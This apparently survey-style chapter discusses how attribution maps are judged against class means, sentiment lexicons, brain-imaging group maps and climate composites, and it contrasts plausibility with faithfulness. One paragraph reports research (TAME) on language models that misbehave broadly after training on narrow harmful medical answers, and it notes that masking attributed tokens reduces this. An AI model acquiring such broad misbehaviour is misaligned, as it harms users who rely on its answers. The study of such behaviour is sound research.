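Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked whether aligned gradients could make a network robust. Adversarial training would have made the argument circular, so they trained the gradients directly. Their loss for an image x with label y is

L = cross-entropy(x, y) + λ Σ_c [1 − cos(∇z_c(x), r_c − x)].

The sum covers every class c, not just the correct one. The second term encourages the gradient of each logit to point from the image towards r_c, a representative of class c. Ganz and colleagues tried using the class mean, one arbitrary training image, and the image's nearest neighbour among a limited set from the class as r_c. They also tried replacing r_c − x with a direction from a diffusion model.

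The next table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, here limited to changes of length 0.5.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% |
| Towards the class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% |
| Towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% |
| Towards the nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% |
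| Towards the diffusion direction | 78.56% | 55.39% |
| Adversarial training | 86.79% | 60.82% |

Training the network so that its gradients pointed towards class means clearly made it more robust, but lowered its clean accuracy by 12 percentage points. Using one arbitrary photograph per class instead of the mean worked almost as well, so averaging the images contributed little.

The effect varied with the data and the architecture. On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, class-mean targets raised accuracy under attack from zero to 58.90%, above the 46.04% from adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 they raised it to 19.94%. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 reached 13.73% with class-mean targets and 61.02% with the diffusion direction.

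The diffusion direction has a close connection to the class-mean difference. Ganz and colleagues subtract the score for all images from the score for one class, which gives a direction proportional to

D_c(x, σ) − D(x, σ).

At very high noise, the two denoisers return the class mean and the grand mean, so the target becomes the difference between those means. Ganz and colleagues avoided such noise levels because the resulting gradients had little to do with the input image. Their most successful target therefore adapted to each image.

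A gradient that points towards a class mean need not look like one. In the artificial images of McClure and colleagues, an image of class A is the class mean plus noise, so μ_A − x is just the noise with its sign reversed. If a network had learned this target perfectly, its logit gradient for the correct class would score about zero on the correlation check. The class-mean difference would appear only after we subtracted the gradient for another class:

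(μ_A − x) − (μ_B − x) = μ_A − μ_B.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The term −x cancels because it is the same for every class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that any such shared term can alter a logit's gradient without affecting the classifier. Add an arbitrary function g(x) to every logit. The probability of class i becomes

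exp(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

which is what it was before. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g.

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit can produce any score on the correlation check without changing the classifier's predictions or confidence. To make the map for class A equal an image m, we can choose g(x) = m·x − z_A(x), where z_A is the original logit for A. The new logit for A is m·x, and its gradient is m for every input. The correlation is 1.00 if m is the class mean and −1.00 if m is its negative.

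Differences between logits avoid the problem, since (zᵢ + g) − (zⱼ + g) = zᵢ − zⱼ. So do log-probabilities. The log-probability of class i is log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and its gradient is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ.

Adding g to every logit leaves ∇ log pᵢ unchanged. It adds ∇g to the first term and Σⱼ pⱼ∇g to the sum being subtracted, and these are equal because the probabilities add up to 1. McClure and colleagues used the gradient of the probability itself, which is pᵢ∇ log pᵢ and so is also unchanged.

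The gradient of the log-probability is close to zero when a network is nearly certain of its prediction, so small irregularities can dominate it. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapidly varying function to the loss can change this gradient greatly. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. Unlike the logit shift, this alters the model's response to very small changes in the input.

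The logit shift also affects how we should read the experiment by Ganz and colleagues, who trained the gradients of individual logits. If we add −(K/2)‖x − m‖² to every logit, where m is the grand mean and K is large, all the gradients point almost exactly towards m. In the artificial images, their cosine similarity with the class-mean targets is about 0.98, because the noise puts each image much further from the means than the means are from each other. The alignment term of the loss would nearly vanish without any gain in robustness. The trained networks did become robust, so training must have changed the differences between their logits too. But close alignment between a logit's gradient and r_c − x would not prove that a network relies on class means.

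Nobody adds such functions to ordinary networks on purpose, so the visible structure in those networks' logit gradients still needs explaining. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits act as an implicit model of the data. If we read exp(zᵢ) as an unnormalised probability density for images of class i, the logit's gradient is the score of that density. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 to bring this implicit density closer to the data or push it further away. Then they generated images by following the gradients and had a separate network classify the images.

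| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images classified as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density closer to the data | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Density further from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.60% | 80.07% |

In another test, they replaced the pixels that a gradient map ranked lowest and measured the standard network's accuracy. Gradients from the networks trained with the density objective or the length penalty identified the pixels the standard network could do without better than its own gradients did. This doesn't show that those gradients describe their own networks more faithfully. All the networks learned the same task and probably rely on many of the same pixels, and the maps that did better were also less noisy.

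### Do networks use class means?

A network is likely to use class means at the start of training. If a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and its two classes are equally common, the first step of gradient descent on the whole dataset moves the weights exactly along the class-mean difference. In the heartbeat example, the weights start along (1, 0) and end along (1, −3), so their cosine similarity with the class-mean difference falls from 1.00 to 0.32 as the classifier improves.

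Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that deep networks learn in a similar order. The networks first classified images by simple statistics such as means and covariances, and only later used more complex ones. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) works through their example of a single neuron. The neuron's decision boundary first adjusts to the means and variances, and then statistics beyond these turn it closer to the best boundary.

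Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by changing the images. They trained networks on real images and, at intervals, showed them images of one class altered to have the statistics of another. Some alterations mainly changed the average value of each pixel. Others also changed the covariances, using

T(x) = A(x − μ_P) + μ_Q,

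where P is the original class, Q is the target class and the matrix A converts the covariance of P into that of Q. A network that ignored the alteration would keep choosing the original class, so its accuracy with respect to the target class would be well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

On CIFAR-10, all the networks came to assign well over 10% of the altered images to the target class. With alterations that matched each pixel's distribution to the target class and kept the correlations largely intact, the effect lasted from roughly step 16 to step 4,096 of 65,536 and peaked at step 512. When the alterations also changed the covariances, one architecture, ConvNeXt, assigned over 40% of the images to the target class after 1,024 steps. Network size made little difference.

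Belrose and colleagues also tested networks on artificial images that kept only simple statistics of each class. They drew each pixel independently from its distribution within a class, or drew whole images from a Gaussian with the class's mean and covariance. Early in training, some networks classified the independent-pixel images more accurately than real ones. Accuracy on the artificial images usually fell later, often to below chance. It fell little on handwritten digits or Fashion MNIST, where means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images. On house numbers, no network beat chance on images that kept only the first-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues suggest this is because the digits vary too much in colour, font and background.

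These results are stronger evidence of use than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the inputs and observed the predictions. They suggest that the correlation check is more likely to describe a fully trained digit classifier than a fully trained photograph classifier. But a successful alteration doesn't show which pixels the network uses. If two classes differ only in their means, shifting every image by the class-mean difference turns one class into the other, and any accurate model will change its predictions. The model with weights (1, −3) in the heartbeat example would pass this test perfectly despite its cosine of 0.32. To locate the pixels, experimenters would have to shift the means one region at a time.

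Belrose and colleagues extend the idea to text. If we represent each word or word fragment by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the average over many texts gives the frequency of each word or fragment at each position. They tested the Pythia language models on random text that matched the training data only in its word frequencies. The models predicted this text best after roughly 64 to 256 training steps, then got worse until about step 1,024. The larger models later improved again, apparently because they had learned to infer the word frequencies from the text they were given.

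## Class-typical words in text classifiers

Researchers have used checks very similar to the correlation check on text several times. If we represent each film review by its word counts, the class mean is each word's average count in the reviews with one label. The class-mean difference shows which words are more frequent in positive reviews than in negative ones.

### Reference scores for words

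Raw differences favour common words. Suppose "the" makes up 6.0% of the words in positive reviews and 5.8% in negative ones, while "dull" makes up 0.01% and 0.04%. The difference for "the" is nearly seven times as large, although "dull" is much better evidence of the label. Log-odds scores avoid this by comparing ratios:

s(w) = log [ p(w | positive) / p(w | negative) ]

This gives "the" a score of 0.03 and "dull" a score of −1.39. If words occurred independently of each other within a class, adding up these scores over a review would give the best possible classifier. Similarly, the class-mean difference gives the optimal weights for images with independent noise.

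One common substitute is a sentiment lexicon, a list of words that people have scored by hand. The AFINN lexicon, for example, scores words from −5 (strongly negative) to +5 (strongly positive). Another is the coefficients of a logistic regression on word counts, but these describe the regression rather than the model we want to explain.

A single review contains only a small part of the vocabulary, so a correlation over all words would mostly compare zeros. Researchers therefore usually combine each word's attributions over many reviews before correlating them with the reference scores. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) did this with logistic regression coefficients as the reference scores. On one set of film reviews, its own method had a correlation of 0.76 and Integrated Gradients 0.72, while the other methods reached at most 0.51.

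Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, compared attributions with the AFINN sentiment lexicon. They trained a small recurrent network (an LSTM) on IMDB film reviews and made attribution maps for 1,000 of them. A word gained a point each time it was among a review's five highest-scoring tokens and lost a point each time it was among the five lowest. They divided each word's total by the word's frequency and correlated the results with the words' AFINN scores. The correlation was 0.65 for Integrated Gradients, 0.61 for gradient times input and 0.58 for LRP.

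These correlations leave out words that scored between −0.25 and 0.25, which probably makes the correlations higher. For example, if the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.40 over all words would rise to 0.65 once we removed every word within 1.5 standard deviations of zero.

Integrated Gradients ranked "7" among the top five tokens every time it appeared, giving it the highest score of any word, but its lexicon score is 0. The network had probably learned to use ratings such as "7 out of 10". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained such a rating. The maps were therefore probably right about "7", even though it lowered their agreement with the lexicon. Log-odds scores might have counted "7" as class-typical, because they are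 based on the reviews rather than on people's opinions of words.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández also deleted tokens and measured the network's accuracy. This test ranked the methods in the same order as agreement with the lexicon did. That is some evidence that methods that agree more with a lexicon are also better at identifying the tokens the network uses, but with only three distinct methods, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

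### A review that contains "not dull"

Take the review "A long film, but not dull" and a model that can read negation. Let n be 1 if "not" is present and d be 1 if "dull" is present. The model's score for a positive review is

f = −0.5n − 2d + 4nd,

and the other words have no effect. Each of the two words alone counts against the film, but together they count in its favour.

| Text | Score | Change |
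|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1.5 | |
| Without "dull" | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Without "not" | −2.0 | −3.5 |
| Without both | 0.0 | −1.5 |

Deleting either word alone turns the prediction negative. But a lexicon scores "dull" as negative and the other words as zero. The attribution map that best matches the lexicon marks "dull" as evidence against the film, which wrongly implies that the review would look more positive without that word.

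The next table gives the correlation of three maps with the lexicon, over the six words of the review.

| Map | "not" | "dull" | Correlation with the lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the lexicon | 0 | −2 | 1.00 |
| Effect of deleting each word | 3.5 | 2 | −0.35 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0 | 0.20 |

The Shapley values here treat a missing word as zero, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same result. They predict the effect of deleting both words, 1.5, but not the effect of deleting "dull" alone. The effects of deleting each word alone add up to 5.5 rather than 1.5, so no list of one score per word can match all three deletions.

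Now suppose the model can't process negation and its score is just −0.5n − 2d. It classifies the review as negative. Deleting "not" raises the score by 0.5 and deleting "dull" raises it by 2, so the map of deletion effects is (−0.5, −2) and its correlation with the lexicon is 0.97. A map that marks "dull" as negative is nearly right for this model and wrong for the other, but it agrees equally well with the lexicon in both cases.

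Real models can have this weakness. *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023) found that convolutional and transformer models captured the negation of positive adjectives but apparently not of negative ones. In the convolutional model, adding "not" to a negative adjective could make the phrase even more negative.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) discusses another phrase that causes the same problem, "used to be my favorite", where a favourable word is part of a complaint in a review. A more detailed reference would help. For example, *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes work that built separate lexicons for words in negated and affirmative contexts. Reversing a word's sign after "not" isn't enough. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) found that words with similar scores can form negated phrases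 with very different scores.

Agreement on words also doesn't guarantee agreement on phrases. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), one version of the method gave word scores that agreed well with the coefficients of a word-count model, but its phrase scores had a low correlation with the reference scores.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have one without the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

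They advise against using human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise the correct explanation would already understand the model. They also advise against using human-provided labels, because we need explanations for a model's mistakes too, and the words people expect may not be the ones that produced those mistakes.

Agreement with a lexicon measures plausibility, since people scored the words without knowing anything about the model. Log-odds scores are a less clear case because they come from word counts, but those counts depend on the labels and not on the model, and readers would expect many of the words with extreme scores. High agreement with these scores shows that a map highlights class-typical words, which most readers will find plausible.

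Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would find the explanations more convincing when the model was right. But the highlighted tokens would have nothing to do with how the model made its predictions.

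To test faithfulness, we need to specify what we would change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance. In the example, the map (3.5, 2) is faithful if we delete one word at a time, but not if we delete both at once. Tests based on different assumptions can therefore disagree, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open problem.

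Plausibility may still be a useful sign, because a good classifier of simple reviews probably uses many of the words that people would. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found, in a small sample, a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness in explanations that language models wrote. But plausibility can't reveal the unexpected cases, which are often the reason for making a map.

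### Planted shortcut tokens

Bastings and colleagues tested the faithfulness of feature attributions by adding artificial tokens to real texts, so that they knew what the classifier used. They compared three kinds of shortcut.

- **Single token:** one of two special tokens gives away the label.
- **Token in context:** the special token gives away the label only if another special token is also present.
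- **Ordered pair:** both special tokens are present, and their order gives away the label.

They added examples with these shortcuts to two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, making each dataset 20% larger. They then trained an LSTM and BERT, a pretrained transformer, on the enlarged datasets. On test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, these models were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the shortcut tokens must have caused the difference.

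A good attribution method should rank the shortcut tokens first. The next table gives the share of shortcut tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with the lowest of the nine results in brackets.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.61 (0.37) | 0.98 (0.87) |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 (0.35) | 0.44 (0.29) |
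| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 (0.67) | 0.65 (0.47) |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.85 (0.66) | 0.83 (0.59) |

Integrated Gradients used a zero baseline for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. The method that did best on one model did worst on the other. Small choices also mattered. Each token's gradient has many components, and averaging them instead of taking the gradient's length left BERT's scores between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

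Log-odds scores would identify the single-token shortcuts, because each token appears in only one class. They would miss the ordered pairs in the film reviews, where both tokens are equally common in the two classes and only their order differs. Ranking tokens by the length of BERT's gradient put these tokens at the top 96% to 100% of the time. A correlation with class-typical words would not reflect this success.

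### GECOBench

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) instead define the correct attribution by class association. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia articles about classic novels and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In a second dataset they changed only the words that refer to the subject, so "Aunt" stays the same. The classifier's task is to identify the version, and the correct attribution is the set of altered words.

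They trained different parts of BERT on this task, along with a small attention model without pretraining. When all gendered words differed, every trained model was at least 98.7% accurate. The versions of a sentence differ only in their gendered words, so a model this accurate must use those words.

The benchmark scores a map by the share of its total attribution that falls on altered words. This score isn't lowered when a map gives attribution to only one of several redundant words, unlike the correlation in the earlier example with two copies of the label.

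Integrated Gradients did better than the other attribution methods on every version of BERT, but most methods scored below 0.25 when only the subject's words differed. None matched a baseline that doesn't use the model and scores each word by the covariance between its frequency and the label, with frequencies weighted to reduce the influence of common words. With two classes, this baseline amounts to the difference between the class means.

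Wilming and colleagues chose this standard deliberately and don't claim it measures what the model uses. They suggest that attribution methods fell short partly because they credit suppressor variables and partly because BERT had learned gender stereotypes before the experiment. Retraining BERT's word vectors raised the scores, which fits the second explanation. But new word vectors also change the numbers that some methods multiply by, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model was less biased.

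If an attribution map highlights "kitchen" in a sentence about a woman, the model may be using a stereotype, or the attribution method may be wrong. The benchmark lowers the map's score in both cases, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't tell from the attributions which is happening. Replacing "kitchen" with a neutral word and running the model again would help distinguish them.

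### Token attribution in language models

No study seems to correlate a language model's prompt attributions with average word counts and then test the same tokens by intervention. Some related work does confuse plausible maps with faithful ones, usually when interpreting examples. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) took high scores on relevant word fragments as a sign that models focus on the right parts of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) favours one method in its discussion of examples because the method highlights phrases such as "never boring", though the paper also tests its maps by altering the input.

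Recent studies often rely on interventions for their main results. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measures how much the probability of the correct next token falls. It also runs the reverse test, keeping only those tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses deletion on six models and warns that the results depend on whether one masks or replaces the tokens.

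*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses a sentiment lexicon as a control rather than as the correct answer. The control tests whether features inside a language model merely detect sentiment words, and how well a classifier can do by counting words. If counting words is enough to classify the text well, the task is too simple to show whether an attribution method can handle interactions such as negation.

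Explanations can become more plausible while becoming less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits were closer to the evidence that people had marked. Prompts that steered the models with a rationale also brought the edits closer to that evidence, but those edits changed the models' decisions less often.

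*TAME* (2026) gives an example from training data instead of prompts. It studied models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of harmful medical answers. In a Llama model, medical words made up 2.9% of the training tokens but only 0.44% of the attribution among the top-scoring ones. Words that expressed unwarranted certainty received more than twice their share. Masking the top-scoring 40% of tokens during training cut the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in a Qwen model. A check against topic words would have counted against these attributions, although the masking results supported them.

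Deleting parts of an input can also mislead. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removed parts of a prompt containing a puzzle about how fast people work. Removing the puzzle's size and the work rates changed only one answer in five, while removing a request to convert units changed all five. Without the numbers, the model guessed a small number of hours, which usually matched its original answer. Replacing the numbers with others would have been a better test of whether the model used them.

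An edit can also change the output just by changing the wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the effect of an edit with the effect of rewording that keeps the meaning. For the review above, we would compare the effect of deleting "dull" with that of replacing "film" with "movie".

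## Comparisons with group averages in brain imaging and climate science

The correlation check suits brain scans and climate maps better than most photographs or texts. Researchers can align every scan to a standard brain, and a grid cell on a climate map always covers the same part of the Earth, so an average over many inputs stays sharp. Researchers in both fields often judge attribution maps by how well they agree with such averages, and their results are the most direct evidence of how the check behaves. As before, values without a source are calculations.

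### Decoding mental states

In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) measured the faithfulness of attribution maps and their agreement with group averages. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise what a person was doing or feeling from a functional MRI scan, which shows brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen.

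| Dataset | People | States to tell apart | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | Heat on the arm, thoughts of a break-up | 89.3% |
| Movement | 44 | Left hand, right hand, left foot, right foot, tongue | 96.2% |
| Working memory | 44 | Images of bodies, faces, places, tools | 77.8% |

Thomas and colleagues compared the maps with two references. One was the standard group analysis, which contrasts activity in one state with activity in all the others. This contrast is a difference in class means, scaled by how much the difference varies between people. The other reference came from NeuroQuery, a tool that uses 13,459 publications to predict where activity should occur for a phrase such as "face perception". They measured agreement by mutual information, which detects any statistical relationship between two maps, including nonlinear ones. Pearson's correlation with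 the group analysis gave the same pattern.

To measure faithfulness, they set the highest-scoring voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to zero and recorded what share of voxels they had to zero before accuracy fell to chance. Of the nine methods, those that did better on one of the two measures did worse on the other.

| Methods | Agreement with group maps | Faithfulness in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
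| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Higher | Lower |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP | Lower | Higher |

Thomas and colleagues explain this by redundancy. Large clusters of voxels become active together, and a network needs only some of them. A faithful map marks the voxels the network uses, while the group analysis marks the whole cluster. The earlier calculation with nine identical pixels predicts the same effect.

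But the deletion test also favours the methods in the second row. Suppose three voxels, each with a value of 1, have weights of 4, 3 and −5, and the network is right if the weighted sum is positive. Gradient times input gives (4, 3, −5), so we delete the first voxel and the sum drops from 2 to −2. The absolute gradient, which Thomas and colleagues used, gives (4, 3, 5), so we delete the third voxel first. The sum rises to 7, and the network stays right until we have deleted all three voxels. Both maps describe the network correctly, but the test gives a better score to the one that separates evidence for the answer from evidence against it.

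So the experiment doesn't show that maps of use agree less with group averages in general. By our definition, a network uses every voxel that its output responds to, and Thomas and colleagues say that the gradient methods find a broader set of such voxels. The nine methods also belong to a few closely related families, so they don't provide nine independent comparisons.

The attribution maps went through almost the same group analysis as the scans, so a method that returned each scan unchanged would agree almost perfectly with the group map. Guided Backpropagation, which had the highest agreement overall, tends to copy its input in networks with many filters. The networks in this study had only four or eight filters per layer, so copying probably explains little of the result, but the raw scans would have been a useful baseline.

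### Alzheimer's heatmaps and a meta-analysis

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns*, compared attribution maps with group differences from a separate meta-analysis of 77 comparisons of brain tissue, with 3,817 participants. They trained convolutional networks on MRI scans of 250 patients and 252 healthy controls, and the best network reached 87% accuracy.

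They averaged the absolute scores over all 502 scans, applied a threshold and measured the Dice overlap with the regions in the meta-analysis:

Dice = 2 × (size of the shared region) / (size of one region + size of the other).

Two regions of equal size with a Dice overlap of 0.55 share 55% of their voxels. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on synthetic data, in which they brightened the hippocampus in half the scans and added noise. They made one synthetic set from a single brain and another from 250 brains. The table also includes the weights of a linear support vector machine (SVM).

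| Map | Alzheimer's scans | Synthetic, one brain | Synthetic, 250 brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.550 | 0.703 | 0.804 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.540 | 0.593 | 0.763 |
| LRP | 0.502 | 0.581 | 0.766 |
| SVM weights | 0.479 | 0.694 | 0.744 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that all three attribution methods overlap fairly well with the meta-analysis and that deep networks can give more meaningful brain maps than linear models. The SVM weights have low overlap, but they may still represent the SVM accurately, because correlated noise can pull a linear classifier's weights away from the group difference. An activation pattern would have been a fairer comparison. On the synthetic scans of one brain, the SVM weights also beat two of the three attribution methods.

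The overlaps on the Alzheimer's scans are best cases, because Wang and colleagues tried 17 levels of smoothing with each of 50 thresholds for every method and reported the best of the 850 results. Smoothing raised the overlap by up to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and by more than 0.3 for the SVM. They justify the search on the grounds that the meta-analysis itself contains an unknown amount of smoothing. But they chose the settings using the reference, and a spatial null model would show how much overlap unrelated maps could reach after the same search. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) also warns that how concentrated a map is can influence its measured agreement with a reference.

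Another useful baseline would be the average patient scan minus the average control scan. It needs no network and might overlap with the meta-analysis just as well.

Earlier Alzheimer's studies mostly relied on visual impressions, according to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that studies using LRP and Guided Backpropagation consistently highlighted the hippocampus and other parts of the temporal lobe. But those studies used scans from the same database as Wang and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation.

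A model can also produce a plausible map while relying on a shortcut. Wang and colleagues removed the skull from each scan before training. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* reports that this common step leads Alzheimer's classifiers to learn shortcuts. A shortcut in or near the affected regions would not lower the overlap.

### Brain scans with a known signal

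*Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025) still uses the meta-analysis as the "ground truth" for the maps. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) treats agreement with meta-analyses only as a check of plausibility. Kerstin Ritter and Mohamad Habes worked on both this study and the 2022 Alzheimer's comparison.

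Siegel and colleagues studied a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, comparing its attribution maps for patients with multiple sclerosis and for healthy people. LRP suggested that the network relied more on the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, in the patients, while SmoothGrad suggested that it relied on them less. A researcher could probably find a medical explanation for either result, so plausibility isn't enough to validate a map.

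For a stricter test, they used about 45,000 scans from the UK Biobank and trained networks to predict measurements of a single brain structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. They adjusted each measurement so that only that structure carried information about it. In harder tasks, the networks predicted either an artificial disease based on several structures or the total amount of white matter damage.

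SmoothGrad consistently placed its scores in the correct regions. Grad-CAM often missed those regions, and LRP highlighted large unrelated areas, often on both sides of the brain. The ranking was reversed on ImageNet photographs, so a method's success on photographs is a poor guide to its success on brain scans.

Siegel and colleagues regard any score outside the target structure as verifiably wrong, because accuracy fell to almost nothing when they deleted the structure from the scans. But deleting the target can't rule out a suppressor variable, which predicts nothing on its own and helps only in combination with the target. For example, a network that measures the brightness of one structure might compare it with the rest of the scan. Such comparisons probably aren't the main reason for LRP's errors, since SmoothGrad would also reveal them and its scores fell mostly on the target.

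Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, placed the same artificial lesions on two backgrounds, brain scans and smooth random noise. One class had two small round lesions and the other had none. The quality of the saliency maps varied with the background. The basic rule of LRP did well on brain scans and less well on noise, while PatternNet did better on noise. Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background.

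The correlation check would work badly on these images, because the lesions' positions varied from image to image. Each lesion was 10 pixels wide in an image of 140 × 192 pixels. If lesions were equally likely to fall anywhere in a quarter of the image, the class-mean difference would be a faint, even patch over that quarter. A perfect map of two lesions would have a correlation of only about 0.13 with that patch.

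Class means can be even less useful when both classes have lesions. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) describes the artificial-lesion scans that Gjølbye and colleagues later used to test PatternLocal. Each scan has three to five randomly placed lesions, whose shape differs between the classes. Regular lesions have a compactness (4π × area / perimeter²) above 0.8, and irregular ones below 0.4. For comparison, a circle scores 1 and a square 0.79. If the two kinds of lesion cover similar areas, the class means are nearly the same, so even a perfect attribution map would have almost no difference between them to match.

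### El Niño composites

Climate scientists call an average over similar events a composite. In *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) compared a composite with attribution maps for El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They trained a small network to tell El Niño months from La Niña months, when the same waters are unusually cool, using global maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies (differences from normal). The network classified every month correctly, including those held out for testing.

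The average of the LRP maps for 337 El Niño months and the composite of the same months, compared by eye, both highlighted the tropical Pacific. A map made by adjusting a blank one until the network was as confident as possible that it showed El Niño also resembled the composite in the tropical Pacific, but differed from it elsewhere, for example in the Atlantic.

We know roughly which evidence is sufficient here, because the labels came from an index that averages sea-surface temperatures over a rectangle in the tropical Pacific. A model that averaged the same cells would be almost perfect. LRP also assigned some relevance to the North Pacific, where temperatures vary along with El Niño, and the network may have used those cells too. Toms and colleagues had added a penalty on large weights to make the network use more of the map, which would tend to bring it closer to the composite.

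Toms and colleagues also built a linear classifier. Its weights were a map of how strongly each cell varies with the index, and it was right only 81.5% of the time. They attribute the gap to nonlinear effects that the network captures. But averaging the cells in the rectangle is also linear and would do far better. A more likely explanation is that a map of associations makes a poor set of weights, because it brings in noise from every region that varies with El Niño.

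Composites also average out differences between individual events. The warming was strongest in the eastern Pacific in 1998 and in the central Pacific in 1987, and the LRP maps shifted accordingly. An attribution method that followed each event closely could therefore match the composite less well than one that always highlighted the average pattern.

### A synthetic climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a dataset in which they knew how much each grid cell contributed. They generated a million maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies with 458 cells and the correlations found in real observations. The quantity to predict was a sum of one function per cell:

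y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈), with Cᵢ(0) = 0.

Cell i therefore contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a map of zero anomalies. Each function was made of straight segments with random slopes, and neighbouring cells had similar slopes. A network explained more than 99% of the variation in y, and a linear regression explained 65%.

| Model and method | Average correlation with the true contributions |
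|---|---|
| Network: gradient, SmoothGrad | About 0 |
| Network: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, basic LRP rule | About 0.8 |
| Linear regression: gradient times input | About 0.55 |

The gradient can be correct about the network despite its score. Suppose every function is a straight line, Cᵢ(xᵢ) = bᵢxᵢ, so the contributions are bᵢxᵢ and the gradient is bᵢ. Reversing every anomaly changes the sign of the contributions but not of the gradient, so their correlation changes sign too. The reversed map is just as likely as the original, so even a perfect gradient scores zero on average. Mamalakis and colleagues also stress that sensitivity and contribution are different quantities.

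The linear regression scores low for another reason, which is that it models y poorly. Its map is right about the regression itself, since multiplying the weights by the input gives the regression's contributions exactly. The network may have the same problem to a lesser degree. When neighbouring cells vary together, a network can shift weight between them with little loss of accuracy, which may explain some of the gap between 0.8 and 1.

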